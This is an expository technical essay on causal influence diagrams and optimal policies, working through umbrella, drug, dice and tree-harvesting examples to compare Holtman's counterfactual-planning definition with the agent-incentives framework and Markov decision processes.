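# Optimal policies and counterfactual decision rules in causal influence diagrams

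## Decision diagrams, policies and interventions

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes stand for choices, payoffs, and anything else that affects the outcome. Its arrows show what influences what, and what the decision-maker knows when choosing. Once probabilities and payoff values are added, the diagram determines the average payoff of any way of choosing.

Decision analysts have used influence diagrams since the 1970s to help people make good decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict how a machine-learning system will behave if training has made it good at maximising its objective. Both uses require specifying exactly what changes in the model, and what stays fixed, when the decision-maker chooses differently.

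### Nodes, arrows and tables

Influence diagrams date from 1973, when the Decision Analysis Group at Stanford Research Institute was modelling political conflicts in the Persian Gulf for the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which wanted to know whether to put more intelligence resources there. According to *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams* (Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, 2011), an analyst named Miller devised the drawing, Ronald Howard named it, and the first paper on it was classified. The field treats Howard and Matheson's *Influence Diagrams* (reprinted in 2005) as its founding paper. It presents the diagram as a description that computers can process and people without technical training can read. The decision tree, an older tool, has a branch for every possible sequence of choices and events, so it grows combinatorially as variables are added.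 An influence diagram needs one node for each variable.

Bielza and colleagues illustrate the parts with a stock example, the oil wildcatter's problem. A wildcatter has to decide whether to drill at a site without knowing whether there is oil under it. Before deciding, the wildcatter can run a seismic test to reveal the structure of the rock, which is related to the volume of oil. The diagram has two decision nodes (rectangles), "test?" and "drill?", and two chance nodes (ovals), the oil and the seismic structure, which the wildcatter does not choose. It also has two utility nodes (diamonds), which hold the payoffs. One payoff depends only on whether the wildcatter tests, and the other depends on the drilling and the oil together. The total payoff is their sum.

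The meaning of an arrow depends on the node it enters. The seismic structure has arrows from the oil and the test decision, and its conditional probability table gives the probability of each possible reading for every combination of oil volume and test decision. Arrows into a utility node come from the quantities its payoff depends on, and the node assigns a number to each combination of their values. An arrow into a decision node is an information link. The link from the seismic structure to "drill?" means that the wildcatter sees the reading before deciding whether to drill. There is no link from the oil because the wildcatter does not observe the oil volume before making that decision.

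*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) explains that decision nodes have no table because the decisions come from outside the model. An analyst can therefore add or delete an information link without changing any table, which makes it easy to assess the value of an observation.

The older literature also assumes what Bielza and colleagues describe as "no-forgetting": a decision-maker remembers all earlier observations and decisions. Under this assumption, the diagram can omit the link from "test?" to "drill?". Everitt, Carey and colleagues use a definition without this assumption, in which a decision has access only to what its information links provide.

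A decision rule for a decision node is a function from the information available at that node to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. For example, "drill if the test came back favourable, otherwise don't" is a decision rule for "drill?". A policy consists of one decision rule for every decision node in the diagram, so the wildcatter's policy also needs a rule for "test?". Since nothing points into that node, its rule can only be a fixed answer or a random choice with fixed probabilities.

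With a policy π in place every node has its probabilities, and the expected utility follows by multiplying them together and averaging the payoffs. Write o for the oil, t for the test decision, s for the seismic structure and d for the drilling decision, with π₁ and π₂ for the two rules. Then

V(π) = Σ P(o) · π₁(t) · P(s | o, t) · π₂(d | s, t) · [u₁(t) + u₂(d, o)],

where the sum runs over all combinations of o, t, s and d. The factors P and the payoffs u belong to the problem. Only π₁ and π₂ are up to the wildcatter.

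### What the word "causal" adds

The arrows into chance nodes in an ordinary influence diagram need not represent causes. They only have to get the probabilities right, and two variables can be associated without either affecting the other. Heckerman and Shachter (1994), in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, discuss the standard example of smoking and lung cancer. If smoking causes cancer, starting to smoke raises a person's risk. If instead a gene causes both the cancer and the desire to smoke, starting to smoke does not change the risk. A survey could show the same association in both cases, but the advice to a prospective smoker would be different.

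Heckerman and Shachter found two ways in which an ordinary influence diagram can mislead about causes. First, it can lack an arrow where there is a causal effect. Suppose someone bets on a fair coin, and the diagram shows only the bet and whether the bettor wins. It needs no arrow from the bet to the win, because the probability of winning is one half whichever side the bettor picks. Yet on any given toss, whether the bettor wins depends on the bet. Second, the diagram can suggest an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose smoking affects the lungs, diet affects the heart, and a gene affects both organs. If the diagram omits the gene, it must represent the resulting correlation between the organs another way, and this creates a path from smoking to the heart, although smoking does not affect the heart in this example.

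To remedy this, they reserved the name "causal influence diagram" for diagrams in which a node takes the same state whatever the decision-maker does, provided the states of its parents are held fixed. The coin diagram without its arrow fails this test. The test can detect missing arrows but not superfluous ones, and it concerns only what decisions can affect.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues also require every arrow to reflect the causal structure of the environment, including the part upstream of the decision. Some of their questions concern that part, such as whether a university's grade predictor would have given another prediction had the applicant's race been different. In the 2019 paper, an arrow means that an outside intervention on a node affects the nodes downstream of it and none upstream. For example, tampering with the seismic instrument changes the reading and may change the drilling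 decision, but it does not change whether there is oil in the ground. Ranking policies does not require every arrow to be causal, and the 2021 paper notes that its results on the value of information also hold for non-causal diagrams.

### A model with one function missing

Probability tables are enough to compute expected utility, but they leave some causal questions open. In one version of the coin bet, the bettor wins if the bet matches the coin. In another, the house ignores the bet and pays out on a separate fair draw. Both versions have the same probability table, with a one-half chance of winning for each bet. But if a bettor who backed heads and lost had instead backed tails, the bettor would certainly have won in the first version and certainly have lost in the second.

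A structural causal model distinguishes such mechanisms. It assigns each variable a deterministic function of its parents and of a background variable, which represents everything the model leaves out. All the randomness is in the background variables, so once their values are fixed, the functions determine every other variable in turn.

The *structural causal influence model* carries this over to decision problems. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, introduced it under that name; Everitt, Carey and colleagues credit the original proposal to the statistician Philip Dawid, who in 2002 called it a functional influence diagram. The model has four components:

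- a causal influence diagram whose variables each have finitely many values;
- a background variable for every node, the decision included;
- a function for every node except the decision, which takes the node's parents and its background variable as inputs;
- a probability distribution over the background variables, which are independent of one another.

The model does not specify a function for the decision. A policy supplies one, mapping the decision's observations and its background variable to an action. The background variable allows the policy to be random. Adding the policy gives an ordinary structural causal model, in which all the usual definitions of intervention apply.

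In an example that Carey and colleagues use, a lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, and both the recording and attendance affect the students' test results, which are the utility. The model contains functions for attendance and test results but none for the lecturer's decision. If the lecturer knows how many graduate students are in the class, either "put it online if there are more than ten" or "never put it online" would complete the model.

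The 2021 paper restricts its analysis to diagrams with one decision. With several decisions, each needs its own function to complete the model. Causal influence diagrams and variations on them are still in use. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) develops a similar formalism with extra nodes for discount factors, to handle problems such as choosing how much to consume now and how much later. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses causal influence diagrams to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

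### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three kinds, which correspond to seeing, doing and imagining. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, work through all three on one invented population of patients. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. The drug helps those patients and harms everyone else:

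| | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|
| Resistant (25% of patients) | 100% | 70% |
| Not resistant (75%) | 0% | 30% |

Nobody can observe resistance directly, but 95% of resistant patients have high blood pressure, and no one else in this population does. Physicians see high blood pressure as a reason to prescribe the drug, so they give it to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and 10% of the rest.

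Seeing concerns what we can infer about one fact from observing another. In this example, 74% of patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not, so the drug looks excellent on these figures. With X for the drug and Y for survival, the first figure is written P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.74.

Doing concerns what would happen if someone intervened. If a health official gave the drug to every patient, regardless of the physicians' judgment, only the resistant quarter would survive, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.25. If the official withheld it from everyone, the survival rate would be 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.40. The drug is therefore harmful on average. It looked beneficial because the physicians unknowingly gave it mostly to resistant patients.

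Imagining concerns how a past case would have turned out under a different action, such as whether the drug would have saved patients who died untreated. To answer this, Bareinboim and colleagues take every setting of the background variables in which the patient is untreated and dies. These settings have a combined probability of 0.483. In each one, they switch the treatment on, hold the background fixed, and check whether the patient lives. The settings in which the patient lives have a combined probability of 0.0105, so the drug would have saved about 2% of these patients (0.0105 / 0.483). This is a counterfactual in the strict sense because it concerns the same patients, with the same resistance and luck, under another treatment.

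Answers at one level of the causal hierarchy do not generally settle questions at the next. Pearl's note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* points out that nobody can take subjects who have had a drug and rerun the experiment on them as if they had not. Bareinboim and colleagues prove more generally that, for almost all structural causal models, data from one level leave the answers at higher levels undetermined. Some people are sceptical of the upper levels, and Bareinboim and colleagues mention Dawid as a doubter of the third, although a model built partly to answer third-level questions developed from his functional diagrams.

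Choosing well in an ordinary decision problem is a task at the level of doing. Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions, at this level. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) does the same for the simpler "multi-armed bandit" problems, in which a learner tries options with unknown payoffs.

### Setting a constant and replacing a function

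The official in the drug example made a hard intervention. The intervention do(X = 1) replaces the physicians' prescribing rule with the constant 1, so blood pressure no longer influences who gets the drug. The rest of the model stays the same.

A soft intervention also deletes the old function, but replaces it with another function, which may use any of the node's existing inputs. Suppose the official orders physicians to prescribe the drug to all patients with high blood pressure and only to them. The arrow from blood pressure to treatment remains. With the figures above, 23.75% of the population is treated, all of whom are resistant and survive. The 1.25% who are resistant but have normal blood pressure go untreated and survive at a rate of 70%, and the 75% without resistance survive at a rate of 30%. Total survival is about 47%, compared with 44% under the physicians' old habits and 40%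 under the better of the two constants. The rule does better than either constant because it treats different patients differently.

Choosing a policy is a soft intervention. A structural causal influence model initially has no function for the decision, but once a policy is in place, switching to another replaces that function and changes nothing else. The information links remain, so the decision can still depend on what is observed. A hard intervention on the decision would cut those links, which is equivalent to the special case of a policy that gives the same action for every observation.

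A policy can change only the functions at decision nodes, but Everitt, Carey and colleagues apply soft interventions to other nodes as well. In their definition, a variable has value of control if the decision-maker could reach a higher expected utility by choosing that variable's function along with the policy. The oil in the wildcatter's problem presumably has value of control.

Each policy thus yields its own complete model, with the same environment and the same distribution of background noise. Its expected utility is an average over all of that noise, without conditioning on a particular case that has already happened. Comparing two policies therefore requires no counterfactuals in the strict sense. Koen Holtman's 2021 definition of an optimal policy makes this kind of comparison, using one copy of the diagram for each policy.

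## An umbrella and a forecast: one decision, four copies

Someone leaving the house has to decide whether to take an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.3. Before deciding, the person reads a forecast that is right 80% of the time, on wet and dry days alike. Leaving the umbrella at home is worth 100 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. Taking it is worth 70 in any weather, because it is a nuisance to carry.

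The diagram for this problem has two chance nodes (rain and forecast), one decision node (the umbrella) and one utility node (the payoff). Rain and the umbrella decision both have arrows to the payoff, and rain also has an arrow to the forecast. An information link runs from the forecast to the decision, but none runs from rain to the decision, because the person does not yet know whether it will rain.

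### How a diagram defines a policy

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) gives a procedure for deriving a policy from such a diagram. The paper proposes safety mechanisms for artificial general intelligence (AGI), hypothetical AI systems that match or exceed humans at general problem solving. Holtman uses diagrams to specify what an agent must do, so the procedure must produce exactly one policy.

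In Holtman's drawings, a label above a node names the function that sets the node's value. The label above a decision node is π*, and the procedure determines which function π* stands for.

The procedure needs a score for a whole diagram, which Holtman calls its expected utility. If the diagram has one utility node, the score is the average value of that node. If it has several, numbered by time step from l to h, the score of a diagram a is

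U_a = E(Σ γᵗ · R_t),

where R_t is the payoff at step t and the sum runs from l to h. The discount factor γ is greater than 0 and at most 1, and a value below 1 makes later payoffs count for less. Holtman notes that γ generally has to be below 1 when the time steps never end. Otherwise a policy that earns 1 at every step and a policy that earns 2 would both have an infinite total, and the definition could not rank them. With γ = 0.9 and steps counted from zero, their totals are 10 and 20.

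The optimal policy then follows in four steps:

1. Draw a copy of the diagram, called the helper diagram. In the copy, make every decision node round, like a chance node, and replace the label π* with a new name, π′.
2. Compute the expected utility of the copy for every function that π′ could stand for.
3. Let π* be the function with the highest score. In symbols, π* = argmax U_b, where b is the copy and the maximum is over π′.
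4. If several functions share the highest score, always return the same one of them.

The copy is necessary because the original diagram has no expected utility until a rule is chosen for the decision node. Once that node becomes a round chance node with a candidate rule above it, the copy is an ordinary probability model. The new name avoids circularity, since a copy that still contained π* would use the optimal policy to define the optimal policy. The rest of the diagram, including the information link, stays the same, so each candidate rule is a soft intervention on the decision.

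Holtman also requires every decision node in a diagram to have the same function above it. This has no effect here because there is only one decision.

### Scoring the four copies

The forecast has two possible values and there are two actions, so there are four decision rules and four copies to score. There are also four kinds of day, depending on whether it rains and whether the forecast is correct. For example, rain with a correct forecast has probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The table shows each rule's payoff on each kind of day, with the probability of that kind of day in the heading.

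| Rule | Wet, rain forecast (0.24) | Wet, dry forecast (0.06) | Dry, rain forecast (0.14) | Dry, dry forecast (0.56) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Always leave | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Follow the forecast | 70 | 0 | 70 | 100 | 82.6 |
| Defy the forecast | 0 | 70 | 100 | 70 | 57.4 |

The policy of following the forecast scores highest, so π* is the rule "take the umbrella if the forecast is rain, otherwise leave it". Looking at each forecast separately gives the same answer. After a forecast of rain, the probability of rain is 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63%, so leaving the umbrella is worth about 37 and taking it is worth 70. After a dry forecast, the probability of rain is about 10%, and leaving it is worth about 90.

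The person could also choose at random. Let p be the probability of taking the umbrella after a forecast of rain and r the probability of taking it after a dry forecast. The expected utility is then

V(p, r) = 70 + 12.6 · (p − r).

The four rules in the table are the cases where p and r are each 0 or 1. No mixture can beat the best of them, because the formula is largest when p is 1 and r is 0.

Everitt and colleagues define an optimal policy as any policy that maximises expected total utility in a structural causal influence model, and they do not use a helper diagram. For the umbrella problem, their definition and Holtman's give the same rule. Averaging over the structural model's background variables gives each kind of day the same probability as in Holtman's copy, so each rule's score is the same in both. The same reasoning applies to any problem with one decision and one payoff. With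 several payoffs, the definitions agree if γ is 1, since Everitt and colleagues add utilities without discounting. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also uses maximising expected utility as its criterion for optimality.

Some decision problems have no highest score. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, one always exists because every variable, including the background variables, has finitely many values. There are therefore finitely many functions from observations and background noise to actions, and at least one of them has the highest score. If rules may instead choose actions with any probabilities, there are infinitely many rules. A finite problem with one decision still has a maximum, because a randomised rule's score is a weighted average of the scores of deterministic rules.

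When there are infinitely many actions, there may be no best one. Suppose an agent names a whole number n and receives a reward of 1 − 1/n. Whatever number it names, the next one would give a higher reward. The fourth step of Holtman's procedure handles ties for the best option, but it doesn't help when there is no best option. Even when a maximum exists, finding it may take too much computation, and for those cases Holtman separately defines an approximately optimal policy.

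### A tie between two rules

Suppose the forecast is no longer available, so the information link disappears from the diagram. The decision now has no inputs, so its rule must be constant. Two copies remain, "always take" and "always leave", and both score 70. In the formula for V, the person can't treat the two forecasts differently, so p equals r and the score is 70 for any value they share.

Everitt and colleagues would call both rules optimal, along with every policy that chooses between them at random. Holtman's argmax always returns the same one of the two. The definition does not specify which, so any fixed convention will do, such as taking the first in alphabetical order. Without a convention, π* would not name a single function, and specifying that an agent follows π* would not fully determine its behaviour.

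The choice doesn't affect expected utility, but it can matter a good deal for anything the payoff leaves out. Under one rule the agent carries an umbrella every day, and under the other it gets wet on 30% of days. Whether "the optimal agent carries an umbrella" is true therefore depends on the convention used. This is why Everitt and colleagues look for behaviour that all optimal policies share when they ask what an objective gives an agent an incentive to do.

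### What the forecast is worth

The best score is 82.6 with the information link and 70 without it. The difference of 12.6 is the forecast's value of information. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) defines value of information, for diagrams with any number of decisions, as the highest expected utility with the link minus the highest expected utility without it. Both terms are maxima, so the person can choose a new rule after losing the forecast. An observation is material if this difference is positive.

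The definition also covers variables that the decision-maker does not currently observe. The analyst adds a link from the variable to the decision and checks whether the best score rises. If the person knew for certain whether it would rain, the best score would be 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 100 = 91. That is 8.4 more than with the forecast alone, and the forecast would no longer add anything.

If the forecast is right with probability q, following it scores 49 + 42q and doing the opposite scores 91 − 42q. A forecast that is right half the time is worthless, since all four rules then score 70. One that is right only 20% of the time is worth 12.6, as much as the original forecast, because the person can do the opposite.

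The term *value of information* suggests a price. The gain in expected utility, 12.6, is the most the person should pay for the forecast if utility rises in proportion to money, but in general the gain and the price can differ. *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013) uses the difference in expected utility between two diagrams and notes that, technically, this difference only approximates the value of information.

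The arrows alone don't determine the figure of 12.6, but they can sometimes show that an observation is worthless. An observation is "nonrequisite" if the arrows guarantee that, given the decision and all the other observations, it carries no information about the payoffs the decision can affect. The forecast in the original problem fails this condition because it is connected to the payoff through the rain. If the person also observes the rain, the forecast becomes nonrequisite.

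Everitt and colleagues prove that for diagrams with one decision, this test finds every observation that can be identified as worthless from the arrows alone. If the test classifies an observation as requisite, some choice of probabilities and payoffs makes it material. Other choices may not. For example, the forecast that is right half the time has zero value, even though the arrows are the same.

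The question is harder when there are several decisions, because a later decision may achieve the same result as an earlier one. In one example from van Merwijk and colleagues, the payoff depends on matching a random bit. An early decision can observe the bit and pass it on, but a later decision observes it too, so the early observation adds nothing. They then change the payoff so that it also depends on the early decision, which makes the early observation valuable without changing the arrows.

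They use constructions of this kind to prove that a repeated version of the test is complete for "soluble" diagrams. In a soluble diagram, one can always find the best rule for a decision without knowing which rules the earlier decisions followed. A diagram is always soluble if its decision-maker remembers everything. For diagrams that are not soluble, Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, prove that some conditions in a proposed test are necessary, but do not prove this for all of them.

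### Whether the decision responds to the weather

Materiality concerns what the decision-maker can gain from an observation. Everitt and colleagues also ask which variables influence an optimal decision, including variables that the decision-maker never sees. A policy *responds* to a variable if, for some setting of the background noise, intervening on that variable would change the decision. A variable has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it.

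In the umbrella problem, the forecast has a response incentive because the only optimal rule is to follow it. The rain has one too, although the person cannot observe it. On a dry day with a correct forecast, the person leaves the umbrella at home. If it had been going to rain that day and the forecast had still been correct, the person would have taken the umbrella.

The words "every optimal policy" matter when policies tie. If the forecast is right half the time, following it is one of four optimal rules. A person who follows it responds to it, but there is no response incentive, because always taking the umbrella is also optimal.

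A response incentive and value of information do not always occur together. Everitt and colleagues imagine a university that trains a system to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their example, race affects which high school an applicant attends, the school affects the quality of education, and education affects the grade, while gender has no effect on grades.

An optimal predictor uses the high school, so its predictions respond to race through the school. Race has no value of information, because it adds nothing once the school is an input. If the university removes the high school from the inputs, the response incentive on race disappears and race gains value of information, meaning that the predictor would use it if it were available.

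Everitt and colleagues connect this to *counterfactual fairness*, which requires that a decision about a person would have been the same had a sensitive attribute, such as race, been different. They prove that every optimal policy violates this requirement exactly when the sensitive attribute has a response incentive.

These definitions use counterfactuals in the strict sense, because they compare two decisions under the same background noise. The expected utilities in the table do not contain enough information for all such comparisons. Consider two weather stations that are each right 80% of the time:

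- The first has an instrument that works on 80% of days and gives the reverse of the truth on the other 20%.
- The second reports the truth on 60% of days, and on the other 40% it tosses a fair coin and reports the result.

Suppose someone follows the forecast. With the first station, that person would have decided differently on every day had the weather been different, because changing the weather always changes the report. With the second station, this is true on 60% of days, because on the other days the coin would have landed the same way. Yet each of the four rules has the same expected utility with either station, so we cannot tell the stations apart by maximising expected utility.

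### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

Holtman uses "counterfactual" more broadly. An analyst declares that one diagram models a factual world, which may itself be imaginary. A second diagram, made by modifying the first, defines a counterfactual world. In this sense, the copies for "always leave" and "defy the forecast" model counterfactual worlds for someone who in fact follows the forecast.

Each of the four copies averages over all possible days instead of revisiting a particular one, so the copies are not counterfactual in the strict sense. The score of "always leave" depends on how often it rains, not on how days under that rule match up with days under another.

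Philip Dawid's decision-theoretic approach to causation also compares separate distributions. *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) defines the effect of a treatment as a contrast between the outcome's distribution under a regime where everyone gets the treatment and its distribution under a regime where nobody does. The average effect is the difference between their means. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) says that the interventional worlds in Dawid's approach exist, at least hypothetically, as different distributions.

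Each helper copy can be read as one of these regimes. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives a policy its own post-intervention diagram, and there too interventional probabilities are enough to evaluate the policy.

### Two dice in two worlds

One of Holtman's own examples does need more than this. In a game, a player throws a green die and a red die and adds the numbers. Holtman calls this factual world f, with a score of S_f. The counterfactual world c is the same except that the red die has a six on every side, and the score there is S_c. To illustrate the notation, Holtman writes

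P(S_c > S_f) = 5/6.

This is correct if the green die shows the same number in both worlds. The green die then cancels out, and S_c is higher whenever the ordinary red die shows anything but a six. If each world has its own independent throw of the green die, the probability is about 0.74, because 160 of the 216 equally likely combinations of the two green dice and the factual red die give a higher score in the counterfactual world.

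Holtman's appendix on probability places all random variables, from every diagram, on a single finite set of possible outcomes with fixed probabilities. Each outcome determines both scores, so "S_c > S_f" is a meaningful statement, but the appendix does not determine its probability.

Drawing a diagram commits Holtman only to equations about the variables in that diagram. These equations make each green die fair, but none of them requires the two green dice to agree. They allow the probability that the counterfactual score beats the factual one to be anything from 15/36, about 0.42, to 35/36, about 0.97. The lower limit comes from factual scores of six or less, which always lose because the counterfactual score is at least seven. The upper limit comes from a factual double six, which no counterfactual score can beat.

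The figure of 5/6 therefore depends on the unstated assumption that the green die shows the same number in c as in f. Holtman probably intends this, since the paper claims to define Pearl's system of counterfactuals at a deeper mathematical level, and in Pearl's system both worlds share their background variables. Adding the equation X_c = X_f, where X is the number on the green die, would make the assumption explicit.

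A similar assumption seems necessary later in the paper, where Holtman proposes a test for a learned model of an agent's surroundings. The test requires the model's sensor readings to approximately match the real ones with probability one. If the readings are random and the model does not share its randomness with the real world, even a perfect model could fail the test.

None of this affects the definition of an optimal policy. If the player could choose which red die to use, the expected score would be 7 with the ordinary die and 3.5 + 6 = 9.5 with the altered one. The altered die is better by 2.5 on average, whether the green die is shared, independent or related in some other way. The argmax compares averages like these, each computed from a single copy.

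The relation between the worlds would matter if the decision-maker's objective depended on it. Suppose half of patients survive with a treatment and half survive without it. The treatment might make no difference to anyone, or it might save half the patients and kill the other half. Expected survival is the same in both cases, but a doctor who thinks killing a patient is worse than failing to save one would want to know which is true.

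Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, study objectives of this kind, in which the loss from a decision depends on the outcomes of both the chosen option and the options not chosen. They ask when data can determine the expected loss, assuming that treatment is as good as random among people with the same observed characteristics. They find that this is possible only if the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each option's outcome. The doctor's objective does not meet this condition because it depends on the combination of the two outcomes in the same patient.

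Some objectives that refer to unchosen options meet this condition. In an example from Koch and Imai, a judge can release, supervise or detain someone awaiting trial, and the objective includes a penalty for imposing a harsher measure when a milder one would also have prevented a crime. That penalty can be written as a sum over the milder options, so the judge needs only the separate probability of crime under each one. With two options, an objective of this form always ranks policies the same way as some ordinary objective that depends only on the chosen option's outcome. With three or more, it can favour a policy that no ordinary objective would.

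## A tree to harvest or fell: the same policy as a Markov decision process

The owner of a fruit tree can harvest it each year, which pays 1 and leaves the tree standing, or fell it, which pays 5 for the timber and ends all income. Unlike the umbrella problem, which had a single decision, this problem repeats the same choice every year until the owner fells the tree. Holtman's definition requires the owner to use one function for every choice. Whether this requirement reduces what the owner can earn depends on how long the problem lasts and on what the owner can see.

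The Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual model of repeated choice. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward for each transition, a probability distribution over starting states, and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. The tree has two states, standing and felled. Harvesting keeps it standing, and felling moves it to the felled state, where it stays and yields no reward.

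"Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, so the tree's earlier history doesn't change them. The decision-maker still knows that history. In the broadest sense, a policy for an MDP may depend on every past state and action, change from year to year, and select actions at random. A stationary policy depends only on the present state and uses the same decision rule every year. An optimal policy has the highest expected discounted total reward among all policies, stationary or not.

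### One state, one action and one reward per year

An influence diagram cannot contain a loop, so an analyst has to unroll the repeated problem by year. Each year t gets a state node S_t, a decision node A_t and a utility node R_t. Arrows run from S_t and A_t to the reward R_t and the next state S_{t+1}, and an information link runs from S_t to A_t.

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, draw an MDP this way, except that their reward depends on the state alone. They show three steps and leave the reader to continue the pattern. They omit information links from past states because an optimal policy does not need them, but note that a diagram with those links would also be a fair representation of an MDP.

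Holtman writes the same transition function above every state node after the first, which expresses the usual MDP assumption that the world works the same way every year. The same π* also appears above every decision node, which restricts the agent to stationary policies. These policies are also deterministic, since π* lacks the square brackets that Holtman puts around functions involving chance.

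### Why the best copy is optimal among all policies

Holtman remarks that a planning agent with a perfect model of its environment follows the optimal policy of the corresponding MDP. The derivation below combines Holtman's definition with a standard theorem about MDPs.

In a helper copy with a candidate rule π′ above its decision nodes, the probability of any sequence of states and actions is the product of the probabilities at the copy's nodes: the starting state, then π′, then the transition function, then π′ again, and so on. The sequence has the same probability in the MDP when the decision-maker follows π′, so the copy's score is the expected discounted reward of π′ in the MDP.

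With a discount factor of 0.9 and no end date, a policy that starts with a standing tree can have only two scores, since the action it chooses for a felled tree makes no difference. Always harvesting earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 and felling at once earns 5, so the argmax is to harvest.

So far this shows only that harvesting is the best stationary deterministic policy. No copy represents the plan "harvest for ten years, then fell", or a plan that tosses a coin every spring. To show that none of these does better, we need the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

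v(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) ],

where r(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in state s and the sum runs over next states. For a standing tree, this becomes v = max(1 + 0.9v, 5). The solution is v = 10, because harvesting gives 1 + 9 = 10, which is more than 5.

Grand-Clément's proof of the theorem starts by showing that the equation has exactly one solution. Substituting any guess for the values into the right-hand side gives a new guess. If two guesses differ by at most some amount, the new guesses differ by at most γ times that amount. Repeating the step therefore makes all guesses converge to the same point. For the standing tree, a first guess of 0 becomes 5, then 5.5, then 5.95, then about 6.36, and approaches 10.

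We next choose, in each state, an action that achieves the maximum in the Bellman equation. This gives a stationary deterministic policy whose value in every state is the solution v.

Now suppose a rival follows any policy for one year and then hands over the tree for a payment of v(s′). The rival cannot get more than v(s), because the maximum already covers every action and every random mixture of actions, whatever history led to the choice. The same is true if the rival hands over the tree after any larger number of years. As that number grows, the discounted payment shrinks towards zero, so the rival's total without it cannot exceed v(s) either. Harvesting for ten years and then felling, for example, gives a total of about 8.26.

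This proves that a finite discounted MDP always has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic. The best helper copy is therefore as good as any policy, so Holtman's requirement of a single function doesn't lower the best achievable value. The result is old. *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) adapts the proof in Puterman's *Markov Decision Processes* for finite MDPs so that a computer can check it. As that paper describes it, Puterman's proof begins with policies that may change over time and then shows that a stationary one is enough.

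*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) proves that a stationary deterministic policy is optimal exactly when its own values satisfy the Bellman equation, so the equation also provides a quick test. "Always fell" gives a standing tree a value of 5. Putting 5 into the right-hand side gives max(5.5, 5) = 5.5, so the policy is not optimal. Harvesting once and felling the tree a year later is worth 5.5, more than felling it now.

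The remaining difference between the two definitions is that Holtman scores a copy from a particular starting state, so the argmax does not constrain what a policy does in states the agent never reaches. Suppose the MDP also has a diseased state, in which harvesting gives a reward of 0 and felling gives a reward of 2, and a healthy tree never becomes diseased. If the tree starts healthy, a rule that harvests diseased trees scores as well as one that fells them. Grand-Clément calls a policy "uniformly optimal" if it is best from every starting state. The theorem guarantees that such a policy exists, but Holtman's tie-breaking convention may return a different one. This matters little for Holtman's planning agents, because they construct a new diagram from the current state at every step.

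The optimal policy can be computed without scoring every copy. With A actions and S states there are A^S deterministic rules, so 2 actions and 20 states give more than a million copies. According to *The Fundamental Theorem*, a set of lecture notes on reinforcement learning, methods based on the Bellman equation take time that grows only polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions and 1/(1 − γ).

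### Three years and no discount

Suppose the owner's lease on the land ends after three years and later payments count in full. The best plan is to harvest twice and fell the tree in the last year, which earns 1 + 1 + 5 = 7. Holtman's definition cannot return this plan, because the plan treats a standing tree differently in different years. A single deterministic rule must either fell the tree at once, which earns 5, or harvest every year, which earns 3. The argmax is therefore to fell the tree in the first year, which earns 2 less than the best plan.

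A random rule does slightly better. Let h be the probability of harvesting a standing tree. The tree is still standing in the second year with probability h and in the third with probability h², and in each year that it stands the expected payment is h + 5(1 − h) = 5 − 4h. The total is

V(h) = (5 − 4h)(1 + h + h²) = 5 + h + h² − 4h³.

This reaches its maximum of about 5.30 at h ≈ 0.38. Randomising helps because it gives the owner some chance of harvesting first and felling later, which no deterministic rule allows. The same h applies in all three years, so the score is a cubic in h. In the umbrella problem, by contrast, a random rule's score was a weighted average of deterministic scores, so it could not beat the best of them.

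| Policy | For ever, discount 0.9 | Three years, no discount |
|---|---|---|
| Always fell | 5 | 5 |
| Always harvest | 10 | 3 |
| Best shared rule, randomising allowed | 10 | 5.30 |
| Best policy of any kind | 10 | 7 |

These figures follow from the definition, although the tree is not Holtman's example. The two columns differ because of the end date. *Infinite horizon MDPs*, another set of lecture notes, gives the intuition that, without an end date, the system looks the same from each step onwards, so there is no reason to change the rule. With three years to go, a standing tree's future is different every year.

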